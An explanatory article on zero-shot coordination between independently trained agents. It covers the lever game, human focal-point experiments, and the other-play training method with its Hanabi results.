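# Arbitrary labels and label-free coordination between agents that have never met

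## The problem of coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no chance to agree on a strategy beforehand. It is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn reward. Two driverless cars from different manufacturers face it when they meet on a narrow road, and a game-playing program faces it with every new human partner. Good options are often easy to find in such situations, but several are equally good, and the two parties have to choose the same one.

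### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers play once, each pulling one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, the team scores that lever's value, and otherwise it scores nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Suppose a designer trains two agents on this game by having them play each other repeatedly, each time adjusting both towards whatever earns more. At the start both pull levers more or less at random, so a 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average (the partner matches it one time in ten) and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. If the random numbers at the start of training make one agent lean slightly towards the fourth lever, which is otherwise no better than the other 1-point levers, it becomes a slightly better choice for the other agent. Once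 the other agent leans that way too, the fourth lever becomes better still for the first. Before long both pull it every time and earn 1, the highest possible score.

A second designer who trains a pair the same way also ends up with a perfect pair, but that pair may well pull a different lever, such as the seventh. If so, an agent from one pair earns nothing when matched with an agent from the other. If training is equally likely to settle on any of the nine 1-point levers, two separately trained pairs agree one time in nine, so a mixed pair earns about 0.11 on average. Hu and colleagues ran this experiment with 30 random seeds (starting points for the random numbers). Their agents reached a reward of 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Two agents that both chose the 0.9 lever would have earned 0.9 for certain. Other-play, the training method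 that Hu and colleagues propose, settles on that lever.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, based on what the agent has seen and done so far. Self-play means training or testing an agent with partners from its own training run. Cross-play means testing agents from separate training runs with each other. Let $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the average reward that a team earns when its members follow the policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Self-play training looks for the pair with the highest $J$, while a cross-play test computes $J$ for a team that takes $\pi_1$ from run A and $\pi_2$ from run B. The reward can depend on which policy takes which position, so *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) defines the cross-play return of two policies as the sum over both arrangements.

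"Always pull the fourth lever" is a convention, which is a way of acting or signalling that works only because the partner follows it too, and that an equally good alternative could replace. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example, in which robots that meet head-on can avoid a collision by swerving. Through self-play, each team learns either always to swerve left or always to swerve right. Which side it learns is random, so robots from different teams crash half the time.

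Self-play is known for its success in two-player games such as chess and Go, where this problem does not arise. One side's gain in these games is the other's loss, which makes optimal policies interchangeable. A player can use its policy from one optimal pair against an opponent using a policy from another pair, and lose nothing. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because the value of a policy depends on what the teammates do.

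### The standard model of a team task

The usual mathematical model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these components:

- a set of agents;
- a set of states that the world can be in, with probabilities for the state in which it starts;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a set of observations for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted;
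- an observation function, which gives the probability of what each agent then sees;
- a reward function, which pays one reward to the whole team;
- a horizon, the number of steps after which the task ends.

Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. At each step the agents act simultaneously, and each chooses based only on its own past actions and observations. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the task is cooperative because the agents share a reward, and its execution is decentralised because each agent has only a local view. The lever game is about as small as a Dec-POMDP can get, with two agents, a single state, ten actions each, nothing to observe before the choice, and a horizon of one step.

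The model describes the task but does not specify where the partner's policy comes from, which matters a great deal when the partner is unfamiliar.

### Who the stranger is

Hu and colleagues consider several designers who independently build agents that will have to work together. The designers don't know the tasks in advance and cannot tell each other what their agents learned. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule the designers should all adopt. Treutlein and colleagues specify a test for this problem. Each designer runs the agreed algorithm, which produces a full team, and keeps only one member. The chosen agents then play one round together with fixed policies, so they cannot adapt to their partners.

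In this setting, the partner is a stranger whose designer also prepared it to work with strangers. Ad hoc teamwork, an older field, does not assume this preparation. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) traces the field's formal statement to a challenge by Peter Stone and co-workers, who asked for an agent that can collaborate with "previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which they can all contribute. The designer controls one agent. Its teammates share a common objective with it, but the designer cannot change them or arrange roles or signals with them before the task begins. The survey's running example is a drop-in soccer match among players who are mostly strangers. In much of this research, the agent also learns about its teammates during play. Bard and colleagues recommended, for their own ad hoc challenge, that an agent first watch ten games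 that its future teammates play among themselves. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two settings by how partners are trained, since zero-shot partners come from the same training algorithm and ad hoc partners may come from any.

In the lever game, the best choice depends on whether the partner has also prepared for strangers. Treutlein and colleagues consider an ad hoc agent that trains for a population of self-play agents. Those partners are spread evenly over the nine 1-point levers, so any 1-point lever earns 1/9 on average, while the 0.9 lever earns nothing because none of them pull it. The agent therefore learns to pick a 1-point lever at random. If its partner had also prepared for strangers, it should instead pull the 0.9 lever and earn 0.9. Designing an agent for the wrong kind of partner lowers its score in both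 cases.

Definitions of zero-shot coordination vary. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* notes that the first formulations required partners trained with the same algorithm, while later work also allowed people and partners trained by other methods. Interpreting a good score on zero-shot coordination therefore requires knowing who the test partners were.

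### Structure, labels and symmetry

Two strangers can use the structure of the task or its labels to predict each other's choice. The structure consists of the reward for each option, how actions change the world, and what each player sees. The 0.9 lever stands out structurally because it is the only lever with that reward. A label is a name, colour, position or other mark of an option that affects neither the rewards nor the dynamics of the task. Painting one of the 1-point levers red would not change the game, but two people might well both choose it, making it what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point.

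A program also labels the ten levers, because it stores them in some order. A self-play agent that settles on "lever 4" has learned a position in that list. Another designer who writes the same game from the same description may list the levers in a different order, and then even a seemingly sensible rule like "pull the first lever" can send the two agents to different levers. Hu and colleagues therefore assume that agents share the task description but not its labels. Treutlein and colleagues draw the same distinction in different terms, calling structural information endogenous and any extra meaning attached to the options exogenous.

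The mathematical tool for saying which options differ only in their labels is symmetry. A symmetry of a task is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the dynamics and the rewards unchanged. Hu and colleagues write it as a one-to-one map $\phi$. For the dynamics the condition is

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $P$ is the transition function, $s$ the current state, $a$ the joint action and $s'$ the next state. The same must hold for rewards and observations. In the lever game only the rewards matter. Swap the fourth and seventh levers for both players and every combination of pulls pays what it paid before, so the swap is a symmetry, and so is any other reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers. There are 9!, or 362,880, of these (counting the one that moves nothing). Swapping the fourth lever with the 0.9 lever is not a symmetry, because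 it changes what a pair earns by agreeing on the fourth. Symmetries need not be reshufflings of a list, either. Hu and colleagues also describe a robot in a square room with its goal in the middle: flip the room left to right, exchange the commands "left" and "right", and the task is the same.

A symmetry carries policies along with it. Under the swap above, "always pull the fourth lever" turns into "always pull the seventh". The two policies are equally good with a copy of themselves and worthless with each other, which is just what separate self-play runs produce. An equivariant policy cannot split in this way. It treats symmetric situations alike, so that relabelling the task relabels its actions in the same way:

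$$\pi(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau)$$

for every symmetry $\phi$, where $a$ is now the agent's own action and $\tau$ is the history of what it has done and seen. In the lever game there is no history, and the condition boils down to giving all nine 1-point levers the same probability.

That leaves a single number to choose, the probability $q$ of pulling the 0.9 lever. Two agents with the same $q$ earn on average

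$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}.$$

With $q = 0$ they earn about 0.11, and with $q = 1$ they earn 0.9, the formula's maximum. Pulling all ten levers with equal probability ($q = 0.1$) is also equivariant, and it earns 0.099. Although equivariance rules out one way of failing, it does not by itself make a good partner. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) make this general point in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, noting that a uniformly random policy is equivariant.

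### Hanabi

Most of the experiments in this field use Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold four or five cards and can see everyone's hand except their own. Together they try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that kind in one partner's hand. The team starts with eight information tokens, and each hint uses one, while each discard recovers one. If a player plays a card that is not the next one in its colour, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for every card in the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Losing all three lives ends the game with a score of 0, although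 some studies let the team keep its points, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

Hints are too scarce to describe every card. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, but it has 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank. Good teams therefore use conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning. Some conventions depend on particular colours. One team might use a red hint for "play your newest card" and a blue hint for "discard your oldest", and another might do the reverse. The rules treat all the colours alike, so each of the 5! = 120 ways of permuting them is a symmetry of the game. The red-and-blue code breaks that symmetry, but the convention "name the colour of the card your partner should play" preserves it, because permuting the colours in the deck changes the hint in the same way.

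Bard and colleagues took ten agents from separate runs of one self-play method and tested them in every two-player pairing. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but far less with each other, and some scored essentially nothing with any other agent. One agent used colour hints to signal that its partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to signal which card to play. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with a stronger learning method, the Simplified Action Decoder. Their twelve models, which differed in network design and random seed, averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

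Separate self-play runs can also converge on nearly identical strategies, as they did for Rainbow, a second kind of agent that Bard and colleagues trained. They suspect that Rainbow's very short memory left it few strategies to choose from, and that its runs began learning from effectively the same point. Rainbow was also the weaker player, scoring 20.64 points in the two-player game, compared with 22.73 for the best agent of the other kind.

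By 2025, self-play in Hanabi was close to solved, and Dizdarević and colleagues cite a method that averaged 24.61 points. They still called play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, an unsolved challenge. By contrast, Bard and colleagues observe that even human beginners start pointing out playable cards in their first game, and that groups of people with little or no prior agreement often do well.

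People share a great deal of background, and it is unclear how much of it an agent should have. Hu and colleagues also describe a version of the lever game in which all ten levers give a reward of 1. Because the levers differ only in their labels, two agents that ignore labels can only pull at random, and they match one time in ten. If one lever is red and both agents choose the odd colour, they get 1 every time. But an agent that chooses the red lever gets nothing with a partner that chooses the leftmost one, and neither designer can find out beforehand which habit the other's agent has. The dispute is therefore over whether an agent that has to work with strangers should use labels at all or be trained to ignore them.

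## How people use labels to coordinate

If two strangers had to pull the same lever out of ten with equal payoffs, and only one was red, most people would probably pull the red one and expect the stranger to do the same. A label-free method cannot use the color, because its choices depend only on the structure of the task. Economists have studied this habit since 1960, often with similar games, called pure coordination games, in which any match earns the same payoff and a mismatch earns nothing. The payoffs in these games give no reason to prefer one option, so people who match more often than chance must be relying on how the options look or what they are called.

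### Schelling's focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York City, with no agreed place or time and no way of getting in touch. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling also asked people to try to match a partner's call of heads or tails, and 36 of 42 called heads. When they had to match on any positive number, two-fifths chose 1.

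A focal point is an option that each party expects the other to choose because it stands out to both. Salience is the degree to which an option stands out to a given kind of agent. Grand Central was a focal point for Schelling's respondents, although any other meeting place would have worked as well if both people had chosen it.

Suppose Anna is trying to work out where Ben will go, and Ben will go wherever he expects Anna to go. Anna has to ask what Ben expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. This reasoning can go on forever without settling on a place. A conspicuous place lets them stop reasoning and choose, provided that both notice it and each knows the other has noticed it too. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, retell another of Schelling's examples, in which a couple lose each other in a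 department store and each heads for an obvious place, such as the lost-and-found stand. "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal," Schelling wrote, so it doesn't matter whether either of them likes the stand.

Different people find different things conspicuous. Schelling's respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central, and he suspected that this had influenced their answers. A visitor who had always flown to the city might have thought of somewhere else.

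Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) note in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that standard game theory excludes labels "by fiat" and looks at the payoff structure instead. A label-free agent is therefore close to the player that game theorists already assumed, and Schelling objected that real people coordinate better than that player.

### Precedent

An option can also stand out because it worked last time. The philosopher David Lewis developed this idea in *Convention* (1969). He was building on a line of thought that Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces to David Hume. One of Lewis's examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, neither got a call. It would have worked equally well for either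 person to be the one who rang back, and the residents settled on the original caller.

Once a few calls had been handled that way, the next pair had reason to expect the same. According to Lewis, people who know how others solved a problem will find that solution salient, and each will expect the other to find it salient too. Each success adds to the precedent. Lewis also requires a convention to be common knowledge in its population, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that the others do, and so on.

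The two people on the phone don't need to have spoken before, because the whole population shares the precedent. A newcomer who has heard how Oberlin handles dropped calls can get it right the first time, even with a stranger. The agents from a self-play run also have a precedent in the thousands of games they played while training, but an agent from another run has no information about those games.

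People who follow precedent still need salience, because any new situation resembles old ones in several ways. Suppose that after every dropped call so far, the original caller rang back and was also the older of the two. Both "the caller rings back" and "the older person rings back" fit that history. If the younger person places the next call and it drops, the rules conflict. People settle on the first rule because being the caller seems relevant and being older does not. The precedent helps them coordinate only if they share that sense of relevance.

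### Measuring salience

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested Schelling's idea more systematically. They asked two groups of students the same questions. The 88 people in one group could answer however they liked, while the 90 in the other tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. If people match merely because the same things come to everyone's mind, both groups should answer alike.

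People gave very different answers when they were trying to match each other than when they answered freely. Asked for any day of the year, 44% of those trying to match wrote 25 December, compared with 6% of those answering freely. Asked to name a flower, 67% of those trying to match chose the rose, compared with 35%. For heads or tails, 87% chose heads, compared with 76%. When asked for a positive number, people answering freely most often chose 7, with 11% of answers, while those trying to match most often chose 1, with 40%.

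The number question helps separate three kinds of salience. Primary salience is what comes to a person's own mind, and 7 had the most. Secondary salience is what a person expects to come to someone else's mind, so a player who follows it writes 7 if she thinks 7 is popular. An option has Schelling salience if a rule singles it out for anyone trying to match. "Choose the smallest" is such a rule, since it leads everyone to 1, even though few people are especially fond of that number. "Choose your favourite" doesn't qualify because it leads different people to different numbers.

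To compare questions, the researchers use a coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If $n$ people answer and $m_j$ of them choose option $j$, the index is

$$c = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The denominator counts the ordered pairs of different people in the group, and the numerator counts the pairs that agree.

An experiment by Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, provides numbers for a worked case. Seventy-five students at the University of California, San Diego, each chose one of three options: James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin. A student earned $5 for choosing the same option as a partner. The first two are little-known American presidents and the third is a Chinese city. The published percentages correspond to 48 choices of Tianjin, 16 of Buchanan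 and 11 of Pierce, so

$$c = \frac{48 \cdot 47 + 16 \cdot 15 + 11 \cdot 10}{75 \cdot 74} = \frac{2606}{5550} \approx 0.47.$$

Two of these students would match 47% of the time, compared with 33% for two agents choosing at random. Gneezy and Rottenstreich divide the first number by the second to get a normalised index, which is 1.41 here and would be 1 if people did no better than chance.

Their procedure also ruled out the order of the options as a cue, which designers of label-free methods worry about. Each student received the options on face-down cards and shuffled them for fifteen seconds before looking. "Choose the first one" was therefore useless, just as it is for two programs that store the same levers in different orders. The students could still see the names, which were enough to make Tianjin stand out.

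### Two ways of reasoning about a label

Two main theories explain how people use labels to choose. In cognitive hierarchy theory, some players pick what appeals to them, others pick what they expect those players to pick, and still others reason a step further. All of these choices depend on primary salience, meaning which option somebody likes or thinks of first. In team reasoning, a player asks which rule would serve the pair best if both followed it, and then follows that rule. The theories make different predictions when the option that is easiest to single out is not the one that people like or think of first.

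Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues built such cases for *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one Amsterdam question, the options were Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Mannheim stands out as the only one that is not a capital, but it is hardly the first to come to mind. When participants had to guess what someone else had picked freely, 17% said Mannheim. When they had to match a partner, 44% did, an increase that team reasoning predicts.

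The Nottingham participants behaved differently. When they were offered Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, 51% guessed that another person would pick Paris, and 61% chose Paris when trying to match. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts this preference for the famous city over Calais, the odd one out. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that how people reason depends on the context. They were impressed that most people at each site reasoned the same way without discussing it.

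Comparing the Dutch and English answers gives only weak evidence about culture, because the two questions offered different cities. Paris may overshadow Calais more than Berlin or Madrid overshadows Mannheim. The comparison does show that a partner can't safely assume everyone will prefer the odd one out.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich varied the options while drawing all their participants from one university. When they replaced Buchanan and Pierce with George Washington and Abraham Lincoln, only 22% chose Tianjin, down from 64%. The rest split almost evenly between the two famous presidents and often failed to match. With Washington, Lincoln and Shanghai, participants spread their choices over all three, and pairs matched no more often than they would by chance.

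The students could easily see which option was different. In a separate treatment, the experimenters paid people $5 if they and a partner both identified the option that differed from the others. 80% chose Tianjin from the list with Washington and Lincoln, and 92% chose Shanghai from its list. In the ordinary matching game, famous names seem to have led people to think about popularity, even though they could not use it to choose between Washington and Lincoln.

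### When the players want different things

Schelling thought that focal points would also work when the players preferred different matches, because they would care more about agreeing on something than about getting their way. He tested this with another version of heads or tails, in which matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. Sixteen of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other still chose heads. But these questions were hypothetical, and experiments with real money have mostly contradicted his view.

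Crawford and colleagues had pairs of players choose between two options labelled X and Y. When either match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, which gives an expected match rate of $0.76^2 + 0.24^2$, or 64%. In another version, a match on X paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 $5.10, and a match on Y reversed these amounts. The expected match rate fell to 38%, which is below the 50% that random choice would give. It was 46% when the larger payoff was $6 and 47% when it was $10.

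Surprisingly, when the payoffs differed by only ten cents, most people erred by choosing the option their partner preferred: 78% of those in Player 1's position chose X, and 72% of those in Player 2's position chose Y. When the difference was larger, most chose the option they preferred themselves. Crawford and colleagues explain both patterns with level-k reasoning, a version of cognitive hierarchy theory. They assume that an unreflective, level-0 player leans slightly towards the option that pays her more, and looks at the label only when the payoffs are equal. A level-1 player responds best to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player to a level-1 partner, and so on.

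Suppose Player 1 expects a level-0 partner to choose X with probability 0.52. Choosing X then earns Player 1 an average of 0.52 × $5 = $2.60, and choosing Y earns 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so Player 1 gives up the larger payoff and chooses X. Player 2 reasons the same way and chooses Y, and they fail to coordinate. If the larger payoff is $6, choosing Y earns Player 1 an average of 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so both players choose their own favourite and again fail to coordinate. Level-2 players do the opposite of level-1 players in each case, which is why the real choices are mixed. None of these calculations uses the labels X and Y.

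Labels can also help when payoffs are unequal, contrary to that account. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that the same researchers published in 2013. Two players see a table with valuable discs on it and a base for each player. Each privately claims discs, and if both claim the same one, neither earns anything. When one disc lies near each base, "take the one closer to you" is an obvious rule. Such cues raised coordination even when the players wanted different divisions, although conflict still reduced it.

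The bases matter because these players have to choose different discs. Isoni and colleagues point out that two people cannot arrange this without communicating if they look at the same display and can tell themselves apart only as "me" and "the other". With bases, they can use the position of a disc relative to each player to coordinate.

Isoni and colleagues suspected that laboratory games exaggerate the harm done by conflict, because both players know exactly what is at stake for each of them. In the 2019 experiment, some players knew only their own payoffs. This knowledge could not help them coordinate, since they did not know which disc their partner preferred, but they failed to ignore it and, if anything, coordinated slightly worse than players in open conflict. Other players did not know the exact payoffs. The closeness of the discs helped them more, though not as much as it helped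 players who knew that their payoffs were equal.

A more conspicuous label can partly offset the harm that conflicting interests do to coordination. Rojo Arjona and colleagues showed 210 students pictures of a pie with one red slice and one, two, six or ten white ones, and paid pairs for choosing the same slice. Every pie a given student saw had the same number of slices. Students chose the red slice about 20% more often with eleven slices than with two, both when payoffs were equal and when the players had opposed interests of the kind Crawford and colleagues studied. They still chose it less often when their interests conflicted. The extra white slices made little difference in most of the games where some matches paid more unequally, or more in total, than others.

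In a further experiment, the same 98 students saw pies of every size. They chose the red slice more often than before in almost all of the games, and the number of slices no longer affected how often they chose it. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that people who notice the usefulness of the red slice in a large pie then apply the idea to a small one. If so, a label's usefulness depends partly on whether people have recently used a similar one.

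People can also use payoffs to coordinate when no label stands out. Isoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Faillo and co-workers in which two players were paid if they chose the same one of three options. The options paid them 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9. The equal split is structurally unique, and 69% chose it. When that option paid 9 and 8 instead, it was still unique, but only 5.6% chose it. Nearly everyone passed up a safer and more profitable way to coordinate, since a pair choosing at random between the other two options earns an average of only 4.75 each. The 0.9 lever is also unique but slightly worse than the rest, and these results suggest that people may not choose it as readily as an agent trained with other-play does.

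### The value of a label when payoffs are equal

The table gives the probability that two people from the same experiment match in games with equal payoffs. This can be compared with how often two label-free agents would match by choosing at random.

| Options | Experiment | Random choice | People |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Heads, tails | Schelling | 50% | 75% |
| X, Y | Crawford and colleagues | 50% | 64% |
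| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | Gneezy and Rottenstreich | 33% | 58% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | Gneezy and Rottenstreich | 33% | 47% |
| Washington, Lincoln, Tianjin | Gneezy and Rottenstreich | 33% | 34% |
| Washington, Lincoln, Shanghai | Gneezy and Rottenstreich | 33% | 33% |

Labels substantially improved coordination in four of these games and had almost no effect in the other two. The people in each experiment had much in common. For example, Gneezy and Rottenstreich paired business students at a single university with others in the same room, so their figures may overstate how well two people from different backgrounds would coordinate.

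Even these students missed much of the potential gain. When the experimenters asked people to look for the option that was different, their answers would have matched 76% of the time for the list with Buchanan, Pierce and Tianjin, and 87% of the time for the list with Washington, Lincoln and Shanghai. The names were the same as in the matching game, but the instruction gave people a shared rule for using them. Without a shared rule, two strangers who have to match must guess which rule the other will apply.

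## Other-play: training against relabelled partners

In other-play, an agent trains with a partner whose labels change at random from game to game, so habits that depend on particular labels stop earning reward. The designer does not have to guess how a stranger will use labels, but must supply a list of the task's symmetries.

### The objective

Hu and colleagues replace the average reward that self-play maximises, $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, with

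$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of the task's symmetries and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all of them, each counted equally. To compute it, one takes the partner's policy, relabels it in every permissible way, and averages how well the agent's own policy does with the results.

This formula scrambles only one player's labels, whereas two independent designers may each have their own. Two facts about symmetries show that the difference doesn't matter. Relabelling both players in the same way leaves their score unchanged: if both swap the fourth and seventh levers, they match in exactly the cases where they matched before. And if one follows every symmetry in $\Phi$ with the same fixed symmetry, the result is the whole of $\Phi$ again in a different order, much as adding three hours to every hour on a clock face gives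 the same twelve hours. Therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
J_{OP}(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\, J(\pi_1, \phi_2(\pi_2)) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi_2))) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_2(\pi_2)) \\
&= J(\pi_1^{\Phi}, \pi_2^{\Phi}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line applies an extra relabelling $\phi_1$ to both players, which changes nothing, by the first fact. In the third line, $\phi_2$ alone replaces the combination of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. The second fact allows this, because for any given $\phi_1$ the combination is equally likely to be any member of $\Phi$. The last line introduces the name $\pi_i^{\Phi}$ for the uniform mixture. A player who follows this mixture draws one relabelling before the game starts and plays the relabelled version of $\pi_i$ until it ends.

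The other-play score of a policy is therefore the reward two players would get if each scrambled the labels separately, without knowing the other's scrambling. Training on this score means searching for the policy whose uniform mixture over relabellings does best.

### The price of the odd lever

In the lever game, suppose both agents always pull the fourth lever, which is worth 1 point. The 9! symmetries send the fourth lever to each of the nine 1-point positions equally often, so the relabelled partner pulls the fourth lever one time in nine, and the other-play score is 1/9, or about 0.11. The uniform mixture also scores 1/9, because two players who each pick one of the nine levers at random agree with probability $9 \times (1/9)^2 = 1/9$. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so a pair that always pulls it scores 0.9. Hu and colleagues remark that this is the one choice that self-play methods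 would never make.

More generally, let the agents pull the odd lever with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and let it pay $x$ instead of 0.9. Then

$$J_{OP} = x\,q_1 q_2 + \frac{(1-q_1)(1-q_2)}{9}.$$

An agent can divide its remaining pulls among the 1-point levers in any way without changing the result, because the relabelling spreads them evenly. The formula is linear in each probability, so it reaches its maximum where each probability is 0 or 1. If both are 0, the agents earn 1/9 on average. If both are 1, they earn $x$, and if the two differ, the agents never match. Other-play therefore favours the odd lever whenever it pays more than 1/9.

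Other-play would choose the odd lever even if it were worth only 0.12. Two agents that shared a name for one of the other levers could earn 1, so other-play would give up 88% of that reward. With $n$ equally good levers worth 1, other-play chooses the odd lever if it is worth more than $1/n$. The more interchangeable good options a task has, the worse the unique option can be and still be chosen. If the agents have no labels in common, they lose nothing, because they could not have collected the larger reward.

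Training can also fail to maximise the objective. If both agents pull only 1-point levers, neither gains by being the only one to switch to the 0.9-point lever, so training could in principle stop there. In Hu and colleagues' lever experiment, however, the other-play agents found the 0.9-point lever, and agents from separate runs also coordinated on it.

### Why both designers might adopt it

Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of a training method as a game between the designers. Each designer picks a learning rule, which takes a task and returns a policy. A pair of rules is a meta-equilibrium if neither designer could raise the expected reward by changing only their own rule. Hu and colleagues claim that when one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other meta-equilibrium has a higher expected reward.

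The argument for other-play is that, without labels, a rule for choosing policies cannot return "pull the fourth lever" more often than "pull the seventh", so it must return every relabelled version of a policy equally often. Any resulting agent therefore behaves like a uniform mixture of the relabelled versions of some policy. Other-play finds the best such mixture, so no other rule that works without labels can do better.

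This proof assumes that the designers share no labels. If both programs stored the levers in the same order and both designers knew it, "pull the first 1-point lever" would earn 1 and other-play would no longer be the best rule. Treutlein and colleagues object that Hu and colleagues state this condition only informally, relying on an intuitive notion of a task without labels. They also identify a second, unstated assumption that only one policy maximises the other-play score. If two policies tie for the maximum and work badly together, two designers can both use other-play correctly and still build incompatible agents. Treutlein and colleagues show that this can happen even in a game with two levers and two rounds.

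The claim is also limited to partners whose designers made the same choice, since the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a self-play agent.

### Training in scrambled copies of a task

A computer can calculate the score exactly for ten levers, but not for a game like Hanabi, where the agents estimate it by playing. At the start of each training game, each agent draws its own symmetry at random. For the rest of that game, it sees the task relabelled by that symmetry, and the program translates its actions back before carrying them out, so the underlying game stays the same.

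Each agent has to draw its relabelling separately. If both used the same one, whatever looked red to one would also look red to the other, and a private colour code would work as well as it does without relabelling.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues permute only the colours of the cards. Suppose two agents, Anna and Ben, have begun to use a blue hint to mean "play your first card from the left", a trick that *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives as typical of self-play. In the next training game, Anna's copy of the task swaps blue and red, while Ben's shows the true colours. When Anna gives a hint that looks blue to her, Ben sees a red one and does whatever red means to him. Over all 120 permutations, a hint that looks blue to Anna also looks blue to Ben only one time in five, so the trick usually fails and the agents stop earning reward for it.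 A hint that names the colour of a playable card still works, because Anna's "blue" and Ben's "red" refer to the same card.

Hu and colleagues compare other-play to domain randomisation, in which designers vary something that should not matter, such as the camera angle in an object detector's training images, so that the model learns not to depend on it. Other-play changes only what the agents see and how the program reads their actions, so a designer can add it to any self-play algorithm.

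The designer still has to know the symmetries. They are easy to write down for Hanabi, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them is computationally hard in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method that learns symmetries from the task instead.

### The Hanabi results of 2020

Hu and colleagues tested other-play with the Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. They trained SAD with and without other-play, and with and without an auxiliary task in which the network predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or neither for certain. For each of the four combinations, they trained twelve models, using four network designs and three random seeds per design, and had every pair of models play 10,000 games. The table gives average scores out of 25. The last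 column leaves out the worst model of each group.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Hanabi agents trained with other-play drop colour codes, but this lowers their self-play scores by only a few hundredths of a point, a much smaller loss than in the lever game. A good team apparently has enough other ways to pass information.

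Other-play accounts for only part of the 22.07. The auxiliary task has nothing to do with symmetry, yet by itself it raised cross-play scores more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues think it pushes agents to act on grounded information, which is what an action or message reveals under the rules of the task, without any convention. Other-play added about 4.4 points on top of the auxiliary task.

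The 15.32 for other-play alone is also more than eight points below the self-play score. The models with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but those with more complicated networks learned different strategies and scored lower. The worst partner of the best model in this group used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours doesn't disrupt this private convention, because it treats all five colours alike. Nor would it disrupt a rule under which every colour hint means "play your first card". Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to how they implemented other-play in Hanabi. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the gap may come from the method itself, which allows ties between incompatible policies, rather than from imperfect training.

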